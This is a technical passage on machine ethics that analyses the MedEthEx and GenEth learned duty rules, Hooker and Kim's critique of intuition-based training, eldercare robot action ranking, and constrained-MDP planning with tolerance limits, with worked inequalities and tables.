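The rule also gives the ethicists' answer in the other 14 cases, but the program had to generalise in only two of them. If accepting a refusal is right when the patient will probably die, it is also right when the same kind of refusal would have milder consequences, so the antibiotic verdict determines the answer for the other eight fully autonomous refusals. By the same reasoning, the rumour verdict determines the answer in one more case and the chemotherapy verdict in three. In the remaining two cases, a refusal that is not fully autonomous would allow some or severe harm but lose no other benefit. The program got both right by treating benefit as irrelevant once there was harm.

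Outside the 18 cases, the rule can contradict itself. For example, an action that does worse than its alternative on every duty, by 1 on non-maleficence, 3 on beneficence and 1 on autonomy, satisfies the rumour clause. The alternative satisfies it too, so each action supersedes the other. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that this clause was somewhat speculative, and they meant to keep it until a counterexample required the program to tighten it.

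They also thought the rule supported Ross's view that non-maleficence is more binding than beneficence, because any harm justifies trying again, whereas a loss of benefit does so only if it is large. But the harm in these cases comes from the illness, and a worker who accepts a refusal fails to prevent it but does not injure anyone in Ross's sense. The rule better supports the claim that preventing harm matters more than providing an extra benefit, and even that depends on how the two scales compare. Someone who scored the symptom relief in the rumour case as preventing harm would need a different rule.

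### Why no fixed weights fit

Suppose that each duty had a fixed weight instead of a minimum, with $A$ for autonomy, $N$ for non-maleficence and $B$ for beneficence. To compare two actions, one would multiply each differential by its duty's weight and add the results. The preferred action would be the one with a positive total.

The antibiotic verdict then requires

$$3A>4N+4B,\quad\text{so}\quad 3A>4(N+B)$$

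and the chemotherapy verdict requires

$$2N+2B>2A,\quad\text{so}\quad N+B>A$$

If $N+B$ is greater than $A$, then $4(N+B)$ is greater than $4A$. Since $3A$ has to be greater than $4(N+B)$, it must also be greater than $4A$. This is possible only if $A$ is negative, which would make respect for autonomy a reason against an act.

The other two verdicts rule out even that. The rumour case requires $2A>2B$ and the surgery case requires $4B>2A$, so $A$ must lie between $B$ and $2B$. This is possible only if both are positive. No fixed weights of any sign fit all four verdicts.

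The conflict arises because the differentials for harm and benefit double from 2 to 4 between the chemotherapy case and the antibiotic case, while the differential for autonomy rises only from 2 to 3. Any weight small enough for harm and benefit to outweigh autonomy in the chemotherapy case is therefore too small for autonomy to outweigh them in the antibiotic case.

Anderson and colleagues gave the inadequacy of fixed weights as a reason for using inductive logic programming, citing their own 2005 paper. *GenEth* describes a later program that also learns which duties matter. Anderson and Anderson (2014) wrote there that they had formally proved in 2006 that fixed weights are inadequate. The conference paper they cite contains no proof, but the four inequalities show that the claim is correct.

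### Penalties that do fit

A penalty function can reproduce the verdicts if the penalty for disregarding a patient's autonomy depends on the state. Let $n$ and $b$ be the differentials for harm and benefit in favour of trying again, each of which can be 0, 2 or 4. Accepting the refusal carries a penalty of

$$1.25n+0.75b$$

Trying again carries a penalty of 2 if the refusal is not fully autonomous and 9 if it is. Choosing the action with the lower penalty gives the following results in all 18 cases:

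| Preventable harm | Benefit lost | Penalty for accepting | Not fully autonomous (trying again: 2) | Fully autonomous (trying again: 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | Accept | Accept |
| None | Some | 1.5 | Accept | Accept |
| None | Large | 3 | Try again | Accept |
| Some | None | 2.5 | Try again | Accept |
| Some | Some | 4 | Try again | Accept |
| Some | Large | 5.5 | Try again | Accept |
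| Severe | None | 5 | Try again | Accept |
| Severe | Some | 6.5 | Try again | Accept |
| Severe | Large | 8 | Try again | Accept |

These are the verdicts of the four-clause rule. Many other numbers would work, but the penalty for challenging a fully autonomous refusal must be more than three times the penalty for challenging one that is not fully autonomous. If the smaller penalty is $x$, the penalty for some harm must exceed $x$, because some harm alone justifies trying again. Severe harm counts double, so its penalty must exceed $2x$. A large loss of benefit alone also justifies trying again, so its penalty must exceed $x$. The penalties for severe harm and a large loss therefore total more than $3x$, and the penalty for challenging a fully autonomous refusal must exceed that total.

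The scores for autonomy give differentials of 3 and 2, a ratio of 1.5, which is far too small for fixed weights to fit all 18 cases. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal had scored +6 instead of +2, the differentials would have been 7 and 2. Fixed weights of, for example, 1.1 for non-maleficence, 0.6 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would then have fitted every case.

So the verdicts rule out fixed weights only if we also accept the scores. The numbers −1, +1 and +2 rank three descriptions of respect for autonomy, but nobody had measured the distances between them. The learned rule needs only the ranking, whereas a weighted sum also depends on the distances. A developer who uses fixed weights in a penalty function also depends on the scale chosen for measuring violations. Choosing that scale is as much a moral judgement as choosing the weights, and a state-dependent penalty lets the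 developer make the two judgements together.

When these penalties are moved into the planner, a policy only has to keep its expected penalty within the tolerance, rather than minimize it. Suppose a care robot is equally likely to start in any of the 18 cases. The lowest possible expected penalty is $51.5/18$, or about 2.86, and if the tolerance is set to exactly that value, only the ethicists' policy passes. A tolerance of 2.89 already lets the robot accept a refusal that is not fully autonomous and allows some harm, if accepting saves it time.

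### Hooker and Kim's objection to building on intuitions

A method that learns from ethicists' verdicts is only as good as those verdicts. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, argued that moral intuitions are too unreliable for this purpose, because an intuition is not an argument and experiments have found that morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions. They doubted that professional ethicists do better, though they conceded in a footnote that the research they cite examined whether ethicists behave as they say people should, and did not test their intuitions directly. They also saw an inconsistency in the project. One of the main reasons for building self-driving cars, for example, is to remove human error, and training a machine on human intuitions may reintroduce it.

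Hooker and Kim illustrated the risk with a closely related dilemma that the Andersons had used for a medication reminder. A patient declines a drug that would make him a little more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to notify the overseer. The Andersons, following Buchanan and Brock, answered that it should not, because notifying would violate the patient's autonomy for a small benefit. Hooker and Kim looked for a justification in Buchanan and Brock's book and found only an opinion.

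Their own approach defines autonomy through *action plans*, which specify what a person will do and why. An act violates someone's autonomy only if it interferes with such a plan. Suppose you plan to cross the road when no car is coming. I interfere with your plan if I pull you back from an empty road, but not if I pull you out of the path of a car you haven't noticed, because you never planned to cross in front of one.

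By this test, notifying the overseer does not violate the patient's autonomy. The patient may wish that nobody would tell the overseer, but that wish does not count as a plan, and notifying does not stop him from doing anything he planned to do. Hooker and Kim also require that an agent's reasons still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way, and they assumed that notifying passes this second test. Among acts that pass both tests, their theory selects the one with the greatest expected benefit. They took this to be notifying, so their theory implies the opposite of the ethicists' verdict.

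Hooker and Kim then considered a harder case, in which patients who miss their medication lose privileges they had planned to use. Notifying would now interfere with a patient's plan, unless the patient had given informed consent to the arrangement on entering the institution, because the plan would then already allow for losing the privileges. Their rule is therefore to notify only if the patient has consented, and they insisted that consent requires a real explanation and a realistic alternative.

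This is a better rule for an institution than anything MedEthEx could have learned, because none of MedEthEx's scores records whether the patient consented. But the rule rests on Hooker and Kim's definition of autonomy, under which arguing once more with a patient would seem not to violate his autonomy, because he can still refuse. In the original dilemma, the doctor could therefore keep pressing the man who refuses antibiotics on religious grounds, and might even have to if there were a chance of persuading him. Many people would take that as a reason to doubt the definition, and they would then be testing a principle against an intuition. Hooker and Kim's method also depends on human judgement, since a programmer must still decide what the agent's real reasons are and what it is rational to believe.

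Ross compared the moral convictions of thoughtful people to the observations on which a science depends. Scientists correct mistaken observations by checking them against one another and against theory, much as ethicists correct verdicts through reflective equilibrium. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Leigh Anderson added that applied ethicists who know a field have an expertise that others lack.

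Disagreement among the experts is harder to answer. Anderson and colleagues accepted that the program can learn only where ethicists agree, and they chose to build an adviser partly so that it could pass disputed cases to a person. Hooker and Kim replied that a machine acting on its own cannot always do this, because declining to choose is also a choice. The program's training also relied on firmer agreement about this dilemma than ethicists later showed. Anderson and Anderson later compared their programs' answers with those of five ethicists in four fields. The ethicists disagreed most about whether to accept a refusal of treatment, although most of them sided with the program every time.

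Hooker and Kim's last objection is to how autonomy and benefit trade off. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send a manager to prison, because a conviction would satisfy the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one unit of benefit, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh their total gain, but with a single shareholder −2 would be enough. They see no reason why the wrong done to the manager should depend on how many people profit from it.

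This objection applies to the planner, which adds penalties together, but not to MedEthEx, which does not add scores. MedEthEx's antibiotic clause protects a fully autonomous refusal however much harm or benefit weighs against it. In the planner, the penalty of 9 for challenging such a refusal works only because the penalty for accepting one never exceeds 8. If a developer extends the model to cases where a refusal affects other people, such as when the patient has an infectious disease, the total penalty for accepting it can exceed 9, and the planner will then rank overriding the patient as the lesser wrong. A developer who wants such refusals to stand whatever the stakes has to raise the penalty every time the model grows, or forbid the states in which the robot overrides them.

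## Learning the duties as well as their balance: GenEth

MedEthEx learned to balance three duties, but its designers had already chosen those duties and their scales. GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson presented in 2014 and described again in a 2018 journal article, starts with no duties. An ethicist enters cases one at a time. When the verdicts conflict, the program prompts the ethicist to add a duty, widen a scale or change a verdict.

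### How a contradiction produces a duty

GenEth describes an action by its *features*, such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy. Each feature has a whole-number score, positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent, and gives rise to a prima facie duty to minimise or maximise it. The program proposes a duty to maximise the feature if the action judged better has it, or to minimise the feature if the action judged worse has it. The ethicist then confirms or rejects the proposal.

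In their first paper on GenEth, Anderson and Anderson worked through the decision whether to notify an overseer when a patient does not take a medicine. The ethicist entered four cases:

| Case | Right action | Problem | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the dose will harm the patient | Notify | None | Duty to minimise harm |
| The dose would make the patient a little more comfortable | Do not notify | The right action does worse on benefit, the only duty involved | Duty to respect autonomy |
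| The dose would remove debilitating symptoms | Notify | Same scores as the second case, opposite verdict | Wider scale for benefit |
| As in the second case, but the patient does not respond at all | Notify | Same scores as the second case, opposite verdict | Duty to maximise interaction |

In the second case, the program first proposed a duty to minimise benefit, because the right action, not notifying, lacked it. The ethicist rejected this, and the program switched to a duty to maximise benefit. Not notifying then did worse on the only duty involved, but GenEth requires the right action to do better on at least one duty. The program therefore prompted the ethicist for another feature, and the ethicist supplied respect for autonomy.

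In the third case, the ethicist widened the scale for benefit from [−1, +1] to [−2, +2], so that a large benefit no longer had the same score as a small one. The first three cases were enough to recover the rule that the Andersons had previously learned with the duties given in advance, and the fourth extended that rule.

This method suits Ross's theory because he did not claim that his list of duties was complete. But an ethicist can also keep a bad verdict by adding a feature to justify it. Someone who gave opposite verdicts for a rich patient and a poor one could remove the contradiction by adding wealth as a feature. GenEth would then propose a duty to maximise or minimise the patient's wealth and prompt the ethicist to confirm it, which would at least make the assumption explicit.

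*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used a language model to extract dilemmas from four classic books and write each one as a situation with two duties. A logic solver then checked whether a person in that situation could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of 185 dilemmas passed. The solver tests whether two duties conflict and GenEth checks for contradictory verdicts, but neither check can establish that a duty is genuine.

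### Six verdicts about a driver

The main example in Anderson and Anderson is a car that can take control from its driver. It has duties to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. The ethicist gave verdicts on six cases:

1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The car should leave the driver in control.
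2. The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The car should take control.
3. The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. The car should leave the driver in control.
4. The driver, alone in the car, brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind that will hit the car if it brakes suddenly. The car should take control.
5. The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason. The car should take control.
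6. The driver is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake. The car should take control.

GenEth represents each case by the duty differentials of the right action, as MedEthEx did:

| Case | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm | Clauses satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 and 3 |
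| 5 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The last column refers to the five clauses of the rule that GenEth learned from these cases:

1. Lane is at least 1.
2. Collision is at least 1.
3. Harm is at least 1.
4. Speed limit is at least 1 and harm is at least −1.
5. Lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm are all at least −1.

In general, if $\Delta d_i$ is the differential for duty $i$ and $v_{i,j}$ is the minimum that clause $j$ sets for it, the rule is

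$$p(a_1,a_2)\leftarrow\bigvee_j\bigwedge_i\ \Delta d_i\ge v_{i,j}$$

Action $a_1$ ranks above $a_2$ if $a_1$ reaches the minimum for every duty in at least one clause $j$. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes this rule geometrically, as inequalities that divide a space into regions, where each feature is one dimension of the space.

The paper lists case 1 under clause 4 and case 5 under clause 5, but the differentials show that case 1 belongs under clause 5 and case 5 under clause 4. They also show that clause 2 is unnecessary, because case 4 also satisfies clause 3.

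GenEth built the rule in stages, raising minimums and adding clauses as MedEthEx did. After case 1, the rule had one clause, which required an autonomy differential of at least −1. After case 2, that clause also required a lane differential of at least −1. But in case 2 the car is right to override the driver, with an autonomy differential of −2, so GenEth added a second clause requiring a lane differential of at least 1. Case 3 introduced the duties about speed and harm without changing the rule, which already gave the right answer. Case 4 widened the scales for collision and harm and led to a third clause.

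At that point, the rule would still have left control with a driver who was about to run someone over. The original clause accepted any harm differential of −3 or higher, and leaving the driver alone in case 6 has a differential of −2. Cases 5 and 6 led to the remaining changes.

The harm scores are odd. The differential is 4 when a vehicle may run into a driver who is alone in the car, but only 2 when the car is about to hit a person. GenEth does not flag this because both cases satisfy a clause that requires a differential of at least 1.

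### Weights that fit and a rule that contradicts itself

No fixed weights could reproduce the MedEthEx verdicts. Here they can, for example with 1 for collision, 2 for lane, 1 for autonomy, 1 for the speed limit and 2 for harm. The right action then has a positive weighted total in every case:

| Case | Weighted total for the right action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| 3 | 2 − 2 + 4 = 4 |
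| 4 | 1 − 2 + 8 = 7 |
| 5 | −2 + 4 = 2 |
| 6 | −2 + 4 = 2 |

Many other weights would work too. If the weights for autonomy and collision are positive, lane and harm must each weigh more than autonomy. The speed limit must weigh more than half as much as autonomy, but less than autonomy and harm together. The driving verdicts alone would therefore not have required inductive logic programming.

The learned rule also does worse than the weights on some new cases. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian. Compared with leaving the driver alone, taking control scores 2 better on staying in lane and 4 worse on preventing harm. Taking control satisfies clause 1 and leaving the driver alone satisfies clause 3, so the rule ranks each action above the other. With the weights above, staying in lane counts 4 in favour of taking control and preventing harm counts 8 against it,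 so the car correctly leaves the driver alone. Taking control also overrides the driver, which strengthens the weighted result but doesn't remove the rule's contradiction.

Another gap in clause 5 is that it sets no minimum for collisions. An action that does 4 worse than the alternative on preventing collisions, and equally well on everything else, still satisfies it. The better action satisfies it too, so the rule contradicts itself even when nothing counts in favour of the collision.

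Such contradictions are common. Each action ranks above the other in 12,995 (71%) of the 18,225 combinations of differentials that the example's scales allow. Many of these combinations may never occur on a road, but six verdicts leave most of the possible conflicts unsettled.

Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that so few cases could not cover everything an assisted-driving system might face, and expected further cases to refine the rule. If the ethicist added the pedestrian case, GenEth would have to stop clause 1 from accepting a harm differential of −4, and the smallest sufficient change would raise the minimum to −3. But the ethicist scored hitting a person in case 6 as a differential of only 2, and the revised clause would still accept that much harm in exchange for staying in lane until another case ruled it out.

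GenEth looks for combinations of duties that the rule does not yet cover and can suggest what kinds of case to enter next. The ethicists still have to agree on each new verdict. A developer can search the rule for contradictions before using it, since the search requires only the rule and the scales.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson compared GenEth's answers with those of five ethicists in what they called an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by its answers. Each ethicist answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

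The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. But one of them was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person's answers, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. Of the other four, two disagreed with the program on three questions each, one on four and one on seven.

About 60% of the questions came from the cases used for training. The rules fit those cases by construction, so agreement on them shows that other ethicists share the verdicts, which matters for a method that relies on consensus. Only the remaining questions test whether the rules generalise. Each kind of dilemma offers two actions, so random answers would agree about half the time.

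Two of the driving questions were new. In one, a driver braked for a bale of hay with no vehicle behind, and in the other, the driver was slightly over the speed limit. If slight speeding scores half as much as extreme speeding, the car takes control under the learned rule, because clause 4 requires a differential of only 1. With the weights above, the two actions tie. A developer could break the tie either way by slightly adjusting the speed limit weight, without changing any of the six training verdicts.

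Anderson and Anderson thought they could raise the level of agreement by rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features. That would remove some misunderstandings, but it would also make the test easier. A robot has to work out for itself which features a situation has, and the reworded questions would test only the balancing of duties.

### Robots that rank their actions

The Andersons had put a learned rule into a robot before GenEth. In 2010 they programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind patients to take their medicine. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) explains that a doctor or other overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm and benefit at stake, and how long it would take for the harm to occur and the benefit to be lost. The robot uses these to calculate how its duty scores change over time. It reminds the patient when the rule ranks reminding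 above not reminding, and notifies the overseer only when the patient could suffer harm or lose a considerable benefit.

The later *value-driven agent* has more actions to choose from. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a version that cares for elderly people, with six actions and seven duties that the project's ethicist developed using GenEth. The robot first reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the battery is low or whether the patient has refused medicine. A decision tree learned from the ethicist's examples converts these facts into scores for each action. The robot then ranks the actions with a ten-clause rule and carries out the top one.

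Suppose that the battery is full and the patient has refused medicine after a reminder. None of the actions affects the duties to reduce non-interaction or prevent prolonged immobility, and the scores on the other five duties are:

| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
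| Seek a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The table lists the actions in the order the robot ranks them. Warning the patient that it will notify an overseer comes first. Notifying straight away comes second because it prevents as much harm but shows less respect for autonomy. Both rank above seeking a task because, under one clause, an action that does better on harm ranks higher even if it does worse by up to 2 on doing good, whatever its effect on autonomy.

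The scores depend on the situation. In an example from *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), reminding the patient scores +1 on honouring commitments, every other action scores −1, and reminding comes first. The decision tree works much like a state-dependent penalty. Some of its inputs, such as whether the robot has already given a warning, record past events, as do the flags that a planner needs for promises.

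This rule can contradict itself too. With a low battery, the published scores put charging ahead of seeking a task by 3 on readiness and behind it by 2 on doing good, so one clause ranks charging higher and another ranks seeking a task higher. Liao and colleagues say that in such cases neither action is ethically preferable. This matters little when warning the patient ranks above both. For the car, the same reading would make hitting the pedestrian and leaving the lane ethically equal.

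Unlike the planner, the agent uses its ethical assessment to select the best action. Anderson and Anderson (2015) emphasised in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that their rule does this instead of merely checking whether an action is acceptable. Such an agent can therefore have a moral reason to go and help someone, which makes it closer to Ross than the planner is.

However, the ethical assessment stops once the robot has chosen an action. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson say that the top-ranked action becomes a goal, which the robot carries out through steps that the designers do not consider ethically significant. A robot delivering medicine would not assess the noise it makes in a ward of sleeping patients. A planner that assigns penalties to states can penalise that noise at every step.

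Later work has mostly extended the approach to other settings or made its decisions easier to explain. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) presents the agent in simulated and physical form. Liao and colleagues turned the scores and clauses into formal arguments that attack one another, so that the robot can explain, for instance, that it warned the patient instead of recharging because preventing harm mattered more. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) applies similar learning to customer service. Its first rules come from a company's code of ethics, and it learns the missing ones from cases through inductive logic programming.

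### From a ranking to penalties over a plan

The value-driven agent chooses its current action without working out where each option will lead. For instance, it relies on the duty to maintain readiness instead of calculating whether its battery will last until the evening medicine round. Anderson and Anderson recognised this limitation, noting that an action that seems better now might lose its priority if the robot could postpone it but not the alternative. They hoped to include future actions in later versions. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) also argued that automated planning requires more than judging single actions, and extended several ethical principles to whole plans.

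A developer who wants to use GenEth's results in the planner needs a penalty for each duty in each state. The ranking does not supply one, because it shows which of two actions is better but not by how much. In the driving example, all six of the ethicist's verdicts still hold if the weight for harm rises from 2 to 50, but this change can affect which policy the planner prefers. For example, a cautious policy might take control needlessly ten times, while a relaxed one never does so but fails to save one pedestrian. Each needless takeover violates autonomy by 1 and incurs a penalty of 1, so the cautious policy's total is 10. Failing to save the pedestrian violates the duty to prevent harm by 1, as in case 6, so the relaxed policy's total equals the weight for harm, which is lower than 10 if the weight is 2 and higher if it is 50.

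A ranking also has no zero point, because it only compares the actions available in one situation, and some action comes first however bad the situation is. Suppose a care robot promises to read to one resident at three o'clock and then promises to bring another resident tea at the same time. Each promise may be the top-ranked action when the robot makes it, but at three o'clock the best it can do is keep one and break the other. If the developer penalises only departures from the top-ranked action, the robot never incurs a penalty and has no reason to avoid making both promises, so the developer has to penalise the broken promise itself.

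Anderson and Anderson treated time and probability as influences on a feature's score, so a small risk of severe harm might score the same as a certain but mild harm. The planner also multiplies each penalty by the probability of incurring it, so it will discount the harm twice if the developer bases the penalty on a score that already reflects probability.

The missing information has to come from a different kind of verdict. Ethicists would need to compare sequences of actions and risks. Suppose they judge that two needless warnings to a patient are better than one needless notification of the overseer, but that four are worse. If $w$ is the penalty for a needless warning and $n$ the penalty for a needless notification, then

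$$2w<n<4w$$

Suppose they also judge that a one-in-ten risk of a harmful missed dose is worse than one needless notification. If $m$ is the penalty for the missed dose, then $0.1m > n$, so $m > 10n$ and therefore $m > 20w$. Verdicts like these limit the ratios between penalties much more tightly than verdicts on single actions do. They also test whether it is reasonable to add penalties, since ethicists may think that a fourth needless warning is worse than the first.

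The developer must then add transition probabilities, so that the planner can predict how often each kind of neglect will occur, and set a tolerance for the total penalty. A simpler option is to keep the ranking and restrict the planner to the top-ranked actions in each state. That preserves the ethicists' verdicts without penalties, but the robot could never choose a slightly worse action now to avoid a much worse situation later.

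## Computing the best policy within the tolerance

Once the developer has set the transition probabilities, penalties and tolerance, a computer can calculate the best policy. Svegliato and colleagues do this with *linear programming*, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum of unknown quantities subject to limits on other weighted sums. The best policy may have the robot choose at random whether to neglect a duty.

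### One parcel and two routes

Suppose the hospital has promised the laboratory a parcel by noon. The quick route goes through a ward where the patients are certain to be asleep. The long route disturbs nobody but delivers the parcel after noon. Each trip takes only two steps, so the example ignores discounting.

| Route | Task value | Duty neglected | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 10 | Being quiet | 4 |
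| Long | 6 | Keeping the promise | 2 |

If the robot had to use the same route every time, a tolerance of 3 would restrict it to the long one and leave 1 unit of tolerance unused. But a policy can also give a probability for each action. If the robot goes through the ward with probability $p$, then

$$\text{expected penalty}=4p+2(1-p)=2+2p$$

$$\text{task value}=10p+6(1-p)=6+4p$$

The task value rises with $p$, so the planner picks the largest $p$ that the tolerance allows. For tolerances $\tau$ between 2 and 4, this is $p=(\tau-2)/2$.

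| Tolerance | Probability of the ward route | Expected penalty | Task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | No policy passes | – | – |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 3/4 | 3.5 | 9 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 4 | 10 |

### The occupancy measure and the linear program

Larger problems have too many policies to compare one by one. With 20 states and three actions in each, there are about 3.5 billion policies that name a single action per state, even before any mixing. The linear program avoids this by solving for the *occupancy measure*, $\mu(s,a)$, which is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

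$$\mu(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

In the hospital example, the robot passes through each state at most once and there is no discounting, so $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability that a trip includes taking action $a$ in state $s$. With a tolerance of 3, the occupancy of choosing the ward in the post room is 0.5. If the discount factor were 0.9, an action the robot was certain to take on its second step would have an occupancy of 0.9.

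Both the task value and the expected penalty are weighted sums of occupancies. To get either one, multiply the occupancy of each action by the reward or penalty that the action brings on average, then add up the results. The whole problem is therefore linear:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,R(s,a,s')\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{a'}\mu(s',a')=d(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'\\
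& \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_{\delta\in\Delta_{s'}}\phi(\delta,s')\le\tau\\
& \mu(s,a)\ge 0\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a
\end{aligned}$$

In words, the four lines are:

- The objective is the task value: how often the robot takes each action, times the average reward for taking it. (The 2021 paper prints this line without $T$, but the average needs it.)
- The flow constraints, one for each state, keep the robot's movements consistent. The robot must act in a state exactly as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere, with arrivals discounted by one step.
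- The moral constraint adds up the penalties for the duties neglected in each state the robot enters, and keeps the expected total within the tolerance.
- No action can happen a negative number of times.

For the hospital robot, let $w$ and $l$ be the occupancies of choosing the ward and the long route in the post room. The robot has no further choices after that, so the program shrinks to

$$\text{maximise } 10w+6l\quad\text{subject to}\quad w+l=1,\quad 4w+2l\le\tau,\quad w,l\ge0$$

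To turn a solution back into a policy, the planner divides each occupancy by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')}$$

In states that the robot never reaches, the total is zero and any action will do.

The moral constraint adds one row to the program, however many duties there are. Svegliato and colleagues calculate that evaluating it takes at most $3|S||A||S||\Delta|+1$ arithmetic operations and comparisons, where the bars mean "the number of". The hospital model has four states (the post room, the ward, the long corridor and the laboratory), three actions (ward, long route and continue) and two duties, so the bound is 289. The number of states appears twice in the formula, so each yes-or-no flag that doubles the number of states, such as one that records a promise, quadruples the bound. By contrast, the version for divine command theory needs a separate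 equation for every combination of state, action and forbidden state.

Discounted occupancies make later penalties count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 4 on the tenth step counts as about 1.55. A policy can therefore include more neglect and stay within the tolerance if the neglect comes later. A developer can remove the discount if every trip is sure to end, as in the hospital example. A robot that works indefinitely needs some discount or averaging, because even occasional neglect would otherwise add up to an infinite total penalty.

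### The price implied by the limit

Substituting $p=(\tau-2)/2$ into the formula for task value gives

$$6+4\cdot\frac{\tau-2}{2}=2+2\tau$$

Between tolerances of 2 and 4, each extra unit of tolerance therefore adds 2 units of task value. This rate is the *multiplier*, which linear programming software normally reports along with the solution. Above a tolerance of 4, the multiplier is zero because the robot already takes the ward route every time.

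Suppose the developer drops the limit and instead gives the penalty a weight of 2, subtracting 2 from the reward for each unit of penalty. The ward route is then worth $10-2\times4=2$ and the long route $6-2\times2=2$, so every mixture of them is also worth 2. With a weight of 1.9, the ward route is worth 2.4 and the long route 2.2, so the robot always goes through the ward. With a weight of 2.1, the values are 1.6 and 1.8, so it always takes the long route. No weight makes the robot prefer to take each route half the time.

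The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why this happens in general. The multiplier is the right factor for combining two rewards into one, but the combined reward usually has many best policies, and some of them break the constraint. With a multiplier of 2, for example, a robot that always disturbs the ward gets as high a score as any other.

The weight on penalties is still useful for finding the best policy. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and the engineer Keith Ross (1985) studied systems that earn a long-run average reward under a limit on the average penalty. They proved that raising the weight never raises the average penalty, so a planner can increase the weight until the average penalty falls within the limit. If the average penalty jumps past the limit, as the hospital robot's does from 4 to 2, the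 best policy mixes the two policies on either side of the jump with a biased coin.

This complicates the claim by Svegliato and colleagues that their approach "decouples ethical compliance from task completion". The developer sets a limit without having to say how much task value should be given up to avoid disturbing the ward. But with a tolerance of 3, the robot behaves as if each unit of penalty were equivalent to losing 2 units of task value, so disturbing the ward counts as a loss of 8. Someone who finds that trade-off shocking has just as much reason to object to the policy.

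The multiplier changes with the task, while the limit stays the same. If the ward route were worth 1,000 instead of 10, the robot would still take it only half the time, and the multiplier would rise to $(1000-6)/2=497$. If the multiplier were fixed at 2, the robot would always take it. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) object in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* that putting ethics in the reward measures every outcome in the same unit, so enough reward will always make up for a violation.

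The same feature can give equal harms different weights. In another hospital, where the ward route is worth only 7, the multiplier would be 0.5, and disturbing the ward would count as a loss of 2 units of task value instead of 8. The two robots have identical duties, penalties and tolerances, and the harm to patients is the same, yet its weight differs by a factor of four. A developer who thinks that equal harms should have equal weight would want a fixed weight instead.

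A tolerance limit makes the robot's behaviour steadier than a weight on penalties does. Raising the tolerance from 3 to 3.1 raises the probability of the ward route from 0.5 to 0.55, whereas lowering the weight from 2.1 to 1.9 raises it from 0 to 1. The exception is at the lowest achievable penalty, where reducing the tolerance from 2 to 1.99 leaves no policy within the limit.

Nashed and colleagues also argue that writing constraints makes moral assumptions explicit. This is true of the duties, the penalties and the limit. But a developer sees how much a small change in the limit would affect task performance only by looking up the multiplier, which takes no extra computation.

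### Why one constraint needs at most one coin toss

An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that assigns one action to each state. The robot should always pick the better action, and can pick either if two are equally good. A tolerance limit changes this because the best action may use more tolerance than is left, while the next best leaves some unused.

A *constrained MDP* is an MDP with limits on the expected totals of one or more penalties. Eitan Altman set out the theory of these models in a 1999 book. One of its results is that for any policy that uses the full history of states and actions, there is another that uses only the current state, keeps within the same limits and achieves at least as much expected reward. This second policy may have to choose randomly between actions, but only in a few states. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical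 trials* (2024) applies this result to assigning patients to treatments as a trial's data come in.

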